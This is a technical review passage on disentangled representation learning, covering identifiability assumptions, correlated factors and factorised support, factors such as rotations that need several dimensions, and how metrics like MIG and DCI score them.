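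Their Assumption 1 has two parts. Every permitted decoder must have perpendicular columns at every point, and there must be "no purely joint variation". This second part compares two permitted decoders, f and g, that generate the same data. Let u be g's code for an image and h(u) be f's code for it. Scaling the columns of each Jacobian to length 1 gives matrices Q_f and Q_g, and

R(u) = Q_f(h(u))ᵀ Q_g(u)

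is the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that relates the two sets of directions. Suppose that at some point all derivatives of R along single axes are zero, at every order. Then all its mixed derivatives must be zero there too.

A rotation by the angle u₁u₂ breaks this rule. Starting from the origin, changing either coordinate alone leaves the angle at zero, but changing both rotates the directions. Simon and colleagues exclude such cases because the rotation could be attributed only to the two factors jointly.

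Assumption 2 requires the factors' possible values to fill a bounded region that becomes a cube, of any dimension, once each axis is rescaled separately. Every combination of individually possible values is then possible, even if some are rare. For example, high altitude usually comes with low temperature, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. This property is called factorised support, and other methods use it as a training criterion.

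The paper proves two propositions, and both conclude that the factors are identifiable up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each axis:

- Proposition 1 uses Assumption 1 and requires independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian.
- Proposition 2 uses Assumptions 1 and 2 and allows dependent factors.

The proof of Proposition 2 is easiest to follow with two factors. After rescaling, the codes of f and g both fill a square, and the map between them takes sides to sides and corners to corners. It therefore takes any direction along a side to another such direction. Since R preserves right angles, on a side it can swap or reverse the axes but cannot mix them, and it stays constant along that side. Two sides meet at each corner, so all derivatives of R along single axes are zero there. By the rule on joint variation, the mixed derivatives are zero too. Since R is real-analytic,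 it is therefore constant over the whole square, and each axis of one code depends on just one axis of the other.

Without the rule on joint variation, this argument would determine R only on the boundary. The rule is also the hardest part to check, because it concerns every alternative decoder that could have produced the same data.

### A ball on a field

Simon and colleagues illustrate the role of Assumption 2 with the position of a ball on a field. A code could store Cartesian coordinates (x, y) or polar coordinates, the distance r from the centre and an angle θ. Both pairs have perpendicular axes, so perpendicularity does not favour either one. For the polar pair, x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ, so a small change in r moves the ball along (cos θ, sin θ) and a small change in θ moves it along (−r sin θ, r cos θ), and the inner product of these vectors is zero. They prefer the Cartesian pair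 because all combinations of x and y can occur, though whether this is true depends on the shape of the field.

| Field | Coordinates | Perpendicular effects | All combinations possible | Well behaved everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Cartesian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Square | Polar | Yes, away from the centre | No | No |
| Round | Cartesian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Round | Polar | Yes, away from the centre | Yes | No |

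In a square field that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions, any x can occur with any y. But the distance from the center, r, can reach only 1 when the angle θ is zero, and √2 when θ is 45 degrees, so some combinations of r and θ lie outside the field. Coordinates along the two diagonals also restrict each other, because at the end of one diagonal the other coordinate can only be zero. The theorem therefore selects x and y.

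On a round field, the Cartesian pair fails in the same way, because at the largest x the only possible y is zero. Polar coordinates allow every combination, but at the centre changing θ has no effect. The angle also wraps round, so positions at 1 degree and 359 degrees are close together on the field but at opposite ends of the axis, and the code jumps when a ball rolls across 0 degrees.

No other pair of coordinates would satisfy the theorem on a round field, because a well-behaved map from a square would send the square's corners to corners of the field, and a round field has none. If the field were a ring with a wedge cut out, polar coordinates would meet both assumptions. Position on the full disc is still a valid two-dimensional factor, but the theorem does not guarantee two axes for it.

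Replacing Assumption 2 with independence can lead to a similar choice. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere, x and y are independent on the square field, and r and θ are independent on the round one. If instead x and y are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, r and θ are also independent, and the variables in each pair have perpendicular effects. Gresele and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast cannot identify the factors in this case.

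### Tests with trained models

Simon and colleagues tested the theorem with normalising flows, invertible networks whose likelihood can be calculated exactly. They generated data from 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independent or dependent, and mixed them with functions whose Jacobians had perpendicular columns. Only some of these functions preserved angles. For each combination they trained 30 flows with a penalty on the contrast and 30 without, for a total of 720 models.

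All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but only those with the penalty recovered the factors reliably. With six independent factors, the average correlation between a true factor and its matched axis was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without it. Results were similar for dependent factors. Some runs failed, more often with nine factors, because the learned code folded over itself. An extra penalty at the boundary reduced this problem but required some knowledge of the factors' range.

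The data satisfied perpendicularity and factorised support by design, so the experiment shows that training can find the factors when these conditions hold. It provides little evidence about whether real data meet them. The penalty enforced only perpendicular columns, not the rule on joint variation.

A flow trained towards an independent prior has a total-correlation term in its objective, much as a VAE does, but it doesn't usually disentangle. Simon and colleagues attribute the difference to the VAE's diagonal posterior. To test this, they replaced the diagonal posterior in a β-VAE with a flow posterior, which can take more complicated shapes, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. They trained ten models of each kind on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a benchmark of images of three-dimensional objects.

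| Dataset | Score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Mutual information gap | 0.107 ± 0.071 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| dSprites | FactorVAE score | 0.652 ± 0.102 | 0.602 ± 0.100 |
| 3DShapes | Mutual information gap | 0.228 ± 0.179 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |
| 3DShapes | FactorVAE score | 0.839 ± 0.101 | 0.714 ± 0.083 |

The three other scores in the comparison also fell on both datasets. Because the prior stayed the same, the test separates the pressure towards independence from the effect of the posterior's shape, and suggests that the pressure alone is not enough. But a flow posterior changes more than the angles between columns. It adds parameters, allows non-Gaussian posteriors, and may alter how much information the code keeps or which β works best. The comparison also does not include measurements of the angles.

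In an earlier test that changed less, Rolínek and colleagues kept a Gaussian posterior but allowed covariance between the axes, so that rotating the code no longer affected the objective. On dSprites, their disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The decoder's distance from having perpendicular columns rose from 0.76 to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the diagonal posterior contributes to disentanglement by making the axes' effects perpendicular, at least on simple images like these.

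### What the result means for the impossibility theorem

Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows for further assumptions such as Assumption 1. When the other conditions hold, Assumption 1 excludes all but one of the decoders that produce the same images, up to the order and scale of the factors.

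The new result's practical value therefore depends on whether the factors people care about have perpendicular effects. Size and brightness do not, even for the simple grey square. Size and overall contrast, which is roughly brightness times side length, do, but increasing the size while holding contrast fixed makes the square dimmer. A method that requires perpendicular effects could therefore return a sensible pair of coordinates that isn't the pair a person would choose.

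The effects of different factors are probably not perpendicular in photographs either. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, but that does not help much here because the effects are not random. Stronger lighting and lighter skin, for example, both brighten the same pixels of a face. The angle between two effects also depends on how we measure differences between images, so a different contrast curve in the camera can make perpendicular effects no longer perpendicular.

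Simon and colleagues reply that perpendicularity defines what they mean by a factor, so it does not need to be verified in each dataset. This position is consistent, but the theorem then guarantees recovery of factors only in their sense, which need not be size, brightness or anything else with a familiar name. Their penalty also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which they say is too computationally demanding for images.

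Nguyen and Fu consider exact perpendicularity hard to justify and propose a weaker condition. Each factor must influence the measurements in a sufficiently different way, with strong positive effects on some and strong negative effects on others. The effects can overlap and need not be perpendicular, as with lighting and skin tone, and the factors can be dependent. The condition is still an assumption about the unknown decoder, and it requires at least twice as many measurements as factors, which is rarely a problem with images.

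## What happens when the true factors are correlated

People with long feet tend to be tall, but someone who edits images of people may still want separate latent axes for foot length and height, so that either can change while the other stays fixed. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why a model with an independent prior can fit the data better by mixing the two.

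### Why an independent prior favours mixed axes

Suppose that feet are either short or long, that people are either short or tall, and that the population is divided as follows:

| | Short person | Tall person |
|---|---|---|
| Short feet | 40% | 10% |
| Long feet | 10% | 40% |

A model whose axes match the true factors and whose prior is factorised must multiply a probability for foot length by a probability for height. Its best fit gives each combination 25%, so it generates short people with long feet 2.5 times as often as they occur. Its average log-likelihood is 0.28 bits below the optimum, which equals the total correlation of the two factors. If the mismatched combinations never occurred, the model would still give them half of its probability, and the gap would be one bit.

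Now suppose one axis stores foot length and the other stores whether height matches it. These two are independent because height matches for 80% of people at every foot length. Multiplying their probabilities gives the percentages in the table, and the decoder can still recover height from the two axes. The mixed code therefore reaches the best possible likelihood, although its second axis represents neither foot length nor height.

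Träuble and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous factors. If the factors are dependent, the prior factorises, and a smooth invertible map can turn the factors' distribution into the prior, then a model can match the data's distribution only if its code mixes the factors. The impossibility theorem for independent factors is less severe, because a code that separates the factors can match the data's distribution as well as the mixed codes do.

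Träuble and colleagues argue for keeping correlated factors separate, even though a single "body size" axis would reflect the correlation in the data, because the correlation may change when the model meets people of another age or sex, and because users may want to generate unusual combinations. Keeping a protected attribute separate also makes it easier to ignore in decisions where fairness requires that.

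### How trained models behave

The proof concerns only the likelihood. A VAE's diagonal posterior also constrains what the model learns, which might be enough to separate the factors. To test this, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. They used the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six penalty strengths and five random seeds each.

They made a pair of factors correlated by sampling training images with probability proportional to

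exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/(2σ²)),

where c₁ and c₂ are the factors and α matches their ranges. A small σ keeps nearly all images close to a line. All other factors stayed independent.

To measure mixing, the team trained decision trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded how much each axis contributed. Their entanglement score for two factors is high when the same axes contribute heavily to predicting both.

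| Dataset | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | Object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D (a robot arm) | Two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on 3DShapes and much smaller on the other two datasets, where the models separated the factors less well to begin with. In models trained on 3DShapes with size and viewing angle strongly correlated, one axis typically changed both factors together, and another captured the small deviations from that correlation. Most standard disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem, partly because they average over all factors.

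The mixed codes still contained the information, though. The team tested one model on combinations of size and angle that had essentially zero probability in training. The model reconstructed them well, and their codes extended the grid formed by the training codes.

This helps to explain why a few labels were enough to remove much of the entanglement. Using 100 images labelled with the two correlated factors, the team fitted a linear regression from the two mixed axes to the factors and replaced the axes with its predictions. The entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels it fell only slightly further at σ = 0.2, to 0.15. The method failed in some settings, for example when a factor such as colour had no natural order, or when the mixing was not confined to two axes.

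The other remedy was to train on pairs of images that differ in one factor, without labels for which one. The method compares the two codes, estimates which axes have not changed, and makes their values match. Models trained this way were much better disentangled, even though the factors were correlated in the pairs too. They often got a perfect DCI disentanglement score, which is highest when each axis helps to predict only one factor. The method requires collecting such pairs, for instance from neighbouring frames of a video.

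### Requiring every combination to be possible

Without labels or pairs, one can keep single axes but replace independence with factorised support. If S(z) is the set of codes with positive probability, the requirement is

S(z) = S(z₁) × S(z₂) × … × S(z_k).

Foot length and height satisfy this in the first table, because all four combinations occur.

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derive the requirement of factorised support from a causal definition of disentanglement. Under this definition, features are disentangled if none of them causes another, although a hidden common cause may make them correlated. If every possible value of each feature remains possible whatever value the common cause takes, the features must have factorised support, meaning that every combination of their possible values can occur.

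Wang and Jordan count "rabbit" and "sea" as entangled in a collection of animal photographs because rabbits never appear in the sea. But a person can easily tell an animal from its background, and may still want a separate axis for each.

The usual measure of a violation is the Hausdorff distance. Take every combination of individually possible values, find its distance to the nearest combination that actually occurs, and keep the largest of these distances:

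d = max over z in S(z₁) × … × S(z_k) of [min over z′ in S(z) of ‖z − z′‖].

A Hausdorff distance normally also includes the distance in the opposite direction, but here that is zero because every combination that occurs is already in the larger set. Wang and Jordan rescale each axis to run from 0 to 1 before computing the distance, and call the result the independence-of-support score (IOSS).

For example, suppose squares vary in size and brightness, and each factor can be 0, ½ or 1. The combinations form a grid of nine cells, and along its diagonal, larger squares are brighter.

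| Images in the grid | Total correlation | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cells equally common | 0 bits | 0 |
| 98 images in each diagonal cell, 1 in each other cell | 1.42 bits | 0 |
| The same, but no large, dark squares | 1.45 bits | 0.50 |
| Diagonal cells only | 1.58 bits | 0.71 |

The Hausdorff distance stays at 0 as long as no cell is empty, even if some cells are rare. When the corner cell becomes empty, the distance jumps to 0.50, while total correlation barely changes.

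A mixed code stores the sum and difference of size and brightness instead of giving each its own axis. If all nine cells are occupied, the mixed code has a distance of 0.35, and the criterion correctly selects the separate axes. If one combination is missing, the large, dark squares, the distance is 0.42 for the mixed code and 0.50 for the separate axes, so the criterion wrongly selects the mixed code.

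Factorised support is not enough to identify the factors without other assumptions. For example, a map that twists the middle of a square but leaves its edges fixed mixes the factors without changing the support. Wang and Jordan's identifiability theorem excludes such maps by requiring, among other things, that a new coordinate that depends on a factor anywhere depends on it everywhere. Simon and colleagues rely on perpendicular effects instead.

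### How well the support criterion works

Wang and Jordan first tested whether their score can distinguish the true factors from mixed versions of them. They selected images so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8, then mixed these factors with random cubic polynomials. For each pair of true and mixed codes, they recorded whether a measure rated the true code as less entangled.

| Dataset | Support score correct | Total correlation correct |
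|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| SmallNORB | 96.8% | 7.0% |
| dSprites | 98.0% | 16.2% |
| Cars3D | 89.2% | 9.0% |

On three of the four datasets, minimising total correlation would usually have led to the wrong code. Total correlation did far worse than guessing, which would be right half the time.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) independently reached the same criterion and made training with it take less computation. No realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors, so the method requires factorised support only for pairs of axes. For each pair, it combines every value of one axis in the batch with every value of the other and finds the combination furthest from its nearest real code. The penalty is the sum of these distances over all pairs. Shrinking every code to a single point would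 also bring the penalty to zero, but the reconstruction term prevents that.

Checking pairs of factors can miss a restriction that involves three. With two coins and a bit that records whether they match, every pair of values occurs, but only four of the eight triples do. Training in batches can also hide combinations that do occur. In the grid with 98 images per diagonal cell, a random batch of 64 misses a given rare cell about 80% of the time, so the penalty often treats rare combinations as missing.

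The team trained more than 20,000 models. The table below shows median DCI disentanglement scores on 3DShapes, out of 100. The training data were correlated, with σ = 0.1 for the pairs and 0.2 for the last column, but the test data were uncorrelated.

| Method | No correlation | One correlated pair | Three correlated pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
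| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| Support penalty alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with support penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

Adding the support penalty to a β-VAE improved scores in every column, including the one without correlation, so the penalty does more than help the model tolerate dependence. It also helped on dSprites and MPI3D, but scores there were much lower. With one correlated pair on dSprites, the β-VAE scored 9.5 without the penalty and 19.7 with it. Strong correlations still lowered scores, and no method in the comparison came close to solving the case with three correlated pairs.

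The penalty also made the codes more useful for predicting the factors. On uncorrelated 3DShapes data, classifier accuracy improved by a relative 4% when labels were plentiful and 45% when they were scarce.

Other training goals besides support can replace independence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombining parts of different images' codes gives valid images. On 3DShapes, the model's DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs of factors. This is a much smaller drop than in the table above, but it comes from only three seeds and a different kind of model.

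### Range and the specialisation of neurons

Separate work by Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, suggests that factorised support matters even when nobody imposes it. They study when each neuron in an efficient network comes to encode a single variable. Their basic model is a linear autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs perfectly, has no negative activity, and uses as little energy as possible, measured by squared activities and weights.

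A neuron that mixes two variables has activity

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b,

where the baseline b has to be just large enough to keep the activity from falling below zero. The alternative is two specialised neurons with baselines b₁ and b₂. If the variables are uncorrelated and average zero, the varying parts cost the same either way, so mixing saves energy when b² < b₁² + b₂².

If both variables range from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1, the specialised neurons each need a baseline of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If both variables can be at their minimum together, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, for a penalty of 4. But if their sum never falls below −1.2, a baseline of 1.2 is enough, and the penalty is only 1.44. Which arrangement has the lower penalty therefore depends on whether both variables are ever near their minimums together, even if only rarely.

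The full theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition that also involves the correlations between variables, so dependence has some effect. But if every pair of variables reaches all four corners of its range, the neurons specialise however correlated the variables are. In one test, removing a single data point from a corner turned a specialised code into a mixed one.

Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern, though less sharply. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in the region it was. Removing corners from the joint range of these two variables made individual neurons mix the variables much more than adding the same amount of dependence while keeping the corners. An autoencoder trained on more realistic images gave similar results.

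They also apply the theory to grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one published experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places for a day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards the rewards. In another, periods with randomly placed rewards alternated with periods of fixed ones, and the cells continued to encode only space. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but only the first made some combinations of the two impossible. Similarly, in a recurrent network trained on simulated rooms, neurons mixed position and reward only when every room had fixed rewards.

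These results assume perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network sacrifice some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare points. A combination can therefore be possible but too rare to keep the neurons specialised.

### What disentangled means for dependent factors

Dependence also makes it harder to say which code is correct. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that an axis that perfectly encodes a fruit's shape also carries information about its colour, because banana-shaped fruits are usually yellow. This axis would not meet a definition that allows each axis to carry information about only one factor.

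They ask instead what the axis reveals once its own factor is known. An axis Z is minimal for a factor Y if it tells us nothing more about the image X when we already know Y. It is sufficient if the image tells us nothing more about Y when we already know Z. Their scores for these properties are

minimality = I(Z; Y)/I(Z; X) and sufficiency = I(Z; Y)/I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information. They match each axis to its best factor for minimality, match each factor to its best axis for sufficiency, and average the results.

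In the foot and height example, the truthful code scores 1 on both minimality and sufficiency. In the mixed code, the axis that records a match carries no information about foot length alone or height alone, so its minimality is 0. The mixed code therefore averages 0.5 on minimality, and it averages 0.64 on sufficiency. However, the mixed code does better on total correlation, where lower is better, with 0 bits compared with 0.28 for the truthful code.

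Across 36 encoders on each of three datasets, the sufficiency score predicted the accuracy of simple classifiers about equally well at every level of dependence, while most other scores became worse predictors as dependence increased. But the new scores need labels and can't be used as a training objective in their current form. By design, they also penalize mixing less as the factors become more dependent, so if two factors almost always agree, an axis that mixes them scores nearly as well as one that doesn't.

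Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, try to preserve the independence assumption by sorting factors into two levels. They treat simple properties, such as colour and shape, as independent, but allow concepts built from them, such as "apple", to be dependent. However, Almudévar and Ortega use colour and shape to illustrate dependence, and foot length and height are correlated although neither is really a composite concept. Wang and Yao's numerical tests use dSprites, whose factors are independent, so they don't show how the method handles correlated factors.

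### The price of uncorrelated axes

Even when the factors are known, some desirable properties of a code conflict. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, study codes for which the relevant variables, or covariates, have been measured, such as a patient's clinical data. They look for the invertible linear change of the code that best aligns each axis with its own covariate, under different restrictions.

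For two covariates with correlation 0.8, and a code that contains both exactly, their formulas give these correlations:

| Restriction on the axes | With own covariate | With other covariate | Between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Axes uncorrelated with each other | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each axis uncorrelated with the other covariate | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

Making the axes uncorrelated makes each one partly reflect the wrong covariate. Removing the wrong covariate from each axis lowers alignment even more and makes the axes strongly correlated again, in the opposite direction. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that alignment always follows this order, with ties only in special cases, and describe a range of compromises between the first two rows. They found the same order when they transformed the codes of three large image models, using 20 animal classes as covariates.

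Common scores rank different rows as the most disentangled. In the simulations, the DCI disentanglement score was higher for the better-aligned axes, while a score based on the gap between the best and second-best axis for each covariate was higher for uncorrelated axes. The analysis covers only correlation, not independence in general.

### Separate the factors or keep them together

Separating two dependent factors thus requires some criterion other than independence. Labels and paired images work well but take effort to obtain, and factorised support can fail when combinations are missing. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) instead defines factors by how they act on the image, and does not require every combination to be possible. It requires only that, from any code that occurs, each factor can change slightly while the others stay fixed. If size and brightness were continuous, this condition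 would allow a missing corner in their grid, but not data confined to the diagonal.

Another option is to put the dependent factors in one subspace and require independence only between that subspace and the rest. A joint prior over foot length and height can match the four percentages in the first table exactly, so the truthful code no longer loses any likelihood. Nothing then favours foot length and height over other coordinates for the same subspace, but a few labels may be enough to find them later. The repair by Träuble and colleagues was similar, in that it needed the two correlated factors to share two axes that were separate from everything else.

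Grouping is less useful when dependence is widespread. If one factor is correlated with all the others, as in one of the settings Roth and colleagues tested, a rule that groups dependent factors puts every factor in the same subspace, and there is no other subspace to separate it from.

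## Factors that need more than one dimension, and scores that penalise them

Correlation between factors is one reason to group several latent dimensions into a subspace. Another is that some factors do not fit on one axis, even when every factor is independent of the rest. An angle is the simplest example.

### Why an angle does not fit on a line

A continuous encoder cannot store the orientation of a heart as one number and give each orientation a different value. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so a small turn of the heart changes the number only slightly. Over a full turn, the number returns to where it started, so it passes through every value between its lowest and highest on the way up and again, at a different orientation, on the way down.

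Xiang and Li (2020) prove in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that the resulting error reaches 180 degrees, the largest possible. Let f(θ) be the angle that a network reports when the true angle is θ. After a full turn the heart looks as it did at the start, so f returns to its first value, while θ has grown by 360 degrees. The difference θ − f(θ) has therefore grown by 360 degrees, and on the way it must have passed an odd multiple of 180 degrees, where the reported angle is opposite the true one. Training can narrow the range of orientations with large errors but cannot eliminate it.

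Two axes solve the problem. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that the code (cos θ, sin θ), also used for the hue circle, is continuous. Some language models also seem to store days of the week on a circle. Having two axes doesn't guarantee a good code, though. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* describes randomly initialised encoders whose codes wind round the circle the wrong number of times, which makes training harder.

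### Colour and rotations in three dimensions

The same argument covers any factor with two or more continuous dimensions, because such a factor always contains loops. Colour, for example, takes three numbers to specify, and the hues alone form a loop. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) also gives examples of factors made up of many simpler ones. A light source has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. A speaker's voice has a pitch, a speech rate and other attributes that even speech experts cannot fully list.

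Rotations of a solid object raise a further difficulty, because their order matters. If an arrow pointing along the z axis is turned 90 degrees about the x axis, it ends up along the y axis, and a 90-degree turn about the y axis then leaves it there. If the turn about y comes first, the arrow ends up along the x axis, and the turn about x leaves it there. Independent sliders cannot reproduce this, because moving two of them gives the same setting in either order.

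Zhou and colleagues show that rotations in three dimensions have no continuous code with four or fewer numbers. This rules out both of the usual choices, three angles and the four numbers of a quaternion. Five or six numbers are enough. The six-number code keeps two columns of the 3 by 3 rotation matrix, which determine the remaining column because it is perpendicular to both. In their experiments, networks trained to reproduce rotations had mean errors up to 14 times higher with the discontinuous codes than with the continuous ones. Even after training converged, networks using the discontinuous codes were wrong by more than 170 degrees at some rotations.

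### A definition based on transformations

The definition by Higgins and colleagues, which allows subspaces of any dimension, starts from a symmetry group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone and that leave some property of an object unchanged. In their grid world, the transformations move an object horizontally or vertically or change its hue, but keep its identity the same. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. The group acts on the states of the world, meaning that each transformation g turns a state w into another state, g·w.

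The definition assumes that the group is a direct product of subgroups, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. Every transformation is then a unique combination of one from each subgroup, and transformations from different subgroups give the same result in either order. Let f(w) be the code for the image of state w. The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. The transformations also act on codes.
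2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it and then changing the code: f(g·w) = g·f(w). Such a map is called equivariant.
3. The latent space splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ such that Gᵢ changes only Zᵢ.

For a grid with N columns, N rows and N hues, Higgins and colleagues give the code

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

Each of the code's three entries is a complex number on a circle, so the code has six real dimensions in three planes. One step to the right rotates the first plane by 360/N degrees and leaves the other two unchanged. A variant of the β-VAE trained on images of the grid world stored each factor on a single axis instead. Steps became moves along a line, so the code no longer represented the wrap from one edge of the grid to the other.

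Rotations about the x, y and z axes do not form a direct product, because their order matters. Under this definition they must share one subspace, though that subspace can still be separate from the one for colour.

A code that rotates the two position coordinates is acceptable if position counts as one factor, since any basis is allowed within a subspace, but it is entangled if horizontal and vertical position count as two. The subgroups in the definition must therefore be chosen, because the group alone doesn't determine them. In the grid world, one subgroup could move the object to the right, and another could both move it to the right and change its hue. These subgroups commute, and together they generate every combination of horizontal position and hue. The corresponding code stores hue in one subspace and the difference between position and hue in another. Higgins and colleagues regard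 decompositions that mix position and colour as unnatural, and hope that agents can discover the natural ones by acting in the world.

### When shapes have symmetries

An encoder may have to be discontinuous even when each factor has a subspace of the right dimension. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, consider an encoder that stores an object's orientation in one subspace and its shape in another, with no information about shape in the first. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny dent in one corner, turning it by 120 degrees gives almost the same image, since only the dent has moved, but the orientation code must change by a third of a full turn. A smaller dent makes the two images more alike but leaves their codes equally far apart, so the encoder cannot be continuous near a perfect triangle, or near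 any other shape with a rotational symmetry, such as the squares and ellipses in dSprites.

Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder can separate a finite group of transformations from everything else for all possible images. Their proof rests on a simple case, in which images of three pixels shift sideways and the last pixel moves round to the front. Most of these images have three distinct shifted versions, which need three different position codes. An all-black image has only one version, which would need all three codes at once. Blank images are easy to keep out of a dataset, but nearly symmetrical shapes are common.

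Xiang and Li studied networks that estimate the rotation of a point cloud regardless of the order of its points. If the cloud is symmetrical, no continuous network of this kind can always output a correct rotation, even if it uses the extra dimensions of a five- or six-number representation.

Bouchacourt and colleagues trained three kinds of VAE on rotated images of the handwritten digit 4, and all three mostly captured rotation on a single axis. As expected, none did when trained on all ten digits, and the effect of rotation was not confined to any low-dimensional subspace either. The team then gave an autoencoder the true rotation between pairs of images and let that rotation act on only two latent dimensions. On 2,000 random shapes in ten orientations, the model often replaced the shape with a different, stereotyped one. They acknowledge that a larger model might have come closer, though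 the theorem rules out a perfect result.

The objection holds only if the orientation subspace must contain no information about shape. Higgins and colleagues' three conditions do not require this, because their group does not change an object's shape. Without that requirement, the orientation code can be r(cos θ, sin θ), with a radius r that shrinks to zero as the dent disappears. The code is then continuous, and another plane, where the code turns three times as fast as the object, can record the orientation of the perfect triangle. However, the radius then carries some information about shape.

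Bouchacourt and colleagues do without subspaces instead. In their definition, each kind of transformation has its own operator, which acts on the code and may change every latent dimension, and the encoder must be equivariant. For a cycle of K rotations, their operator divides the code into blocks of K numbers and shifts the numbers in every block by the same number of places. A linear encoder learned to rotate the random shapes with this operator but failed with one restricted to two dimensions. Applying several operators in sequence also handled combinations of shifts and rotations, whose order matters. The method needs pairs of transformed images. Its theory covers only finite cycles and does not cover turns in depth, which hide part of an object.

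With this approach, one can edit a factor but can no longer read it from a separate part of the code. The definition is also so permissive that raw pixels satisfy it, because shifting or rotating an image is already an operator on its pixels.

### How common scores reward one axis per factor

Scores also differ on whether a factor may use more than one axis. Carbonneau and colleagues distinguish modularity, which requires each axis to carry only one factor, from compactness, which requires each factor to use only one axis. Higgins and colleagues' definition requires a form of modularity between subspaces but does not require compactness.

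The mutual information gap measures compactness. For a factor v it is

[I(v; z₁) − I(v; z₂)] / H(v),

where z₁ is the axis that carries the most information about v, z₂ is the runner-up and H(v) is the entropy of the factor. The final score is the average over all factors.

The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) start from a model, often a random forest, that predicts each factor from the code. Let R_ij be the importance of axis j for predicting factor i. Completeness, which measures compactness, divides these values by their sum over all d axes to get shares p_ij, and gives factor i the score

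C_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_d p_ij.

Disentanglement, which measures modularity, divides by the sum over all M factors to get shares q_ij, and gives axis j the score

D_j = 1 + Σ_i q_ij log_M q_ij.

Overall completeness is an unweighted average over factors, while overall disentanglement gives more weight to axes with more total importance. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

In a code with four axes, two might store the cosine and sine of a shape's orientation, one its size and one its horizontal position. These three factors are independent, and each has eight equally common values, with the orientations 45 degrees apart. Identifying an orientation takes 3 bits. The cosine and sine each provide 2.25 bits on their own, so the gap is zero. If the two axes are equally important to the predictor, completeness for orientation is 1 + log₄(½) = 0.5.

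| Factor | Mutual information gap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation (cosine and sine axes) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Size | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.83 |

DCI disentanglement is 1, because every axis helps predict only one factor. Storing the orientation as a single number from 0 to 360 would raise the other two scores to 1 as well, so a code that jumps from 360 back to 0 would score higher on both than the continuous one. On dSprites, which has five factors, a model that stores orientation on a cosine axis and a sine axis, and every other factor perfectly, gets an average gap of only about 0.8.

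Carbonneau and colleagues ran a similar test with four angles on eight axes. The gap was 0.0, disentanglement 1.0 and completeness 0.7, close to the 0.67 that the formula gives. Completeness is higher than in the four-axis example because adding axes raises it, even if they are unused. The gap's defect is that it ignores every axis after the top two, so it was also zero when the code held four copies of each factor. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that modularity matters more in practice than compactness, and recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice.

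DCI disentanglement therefore does not penalise a factor for occupying a multidimensional subspace, as long as that subspace consists of whole axes. Rotating the cosine and sine axes within their plane leaves the score at 1. Rotating the entire latent space mixes all the factors on every axis and lowers the score sharply, although the factors still occupy separate, perpendicular subspaces.

### Scoring subspaces in any position

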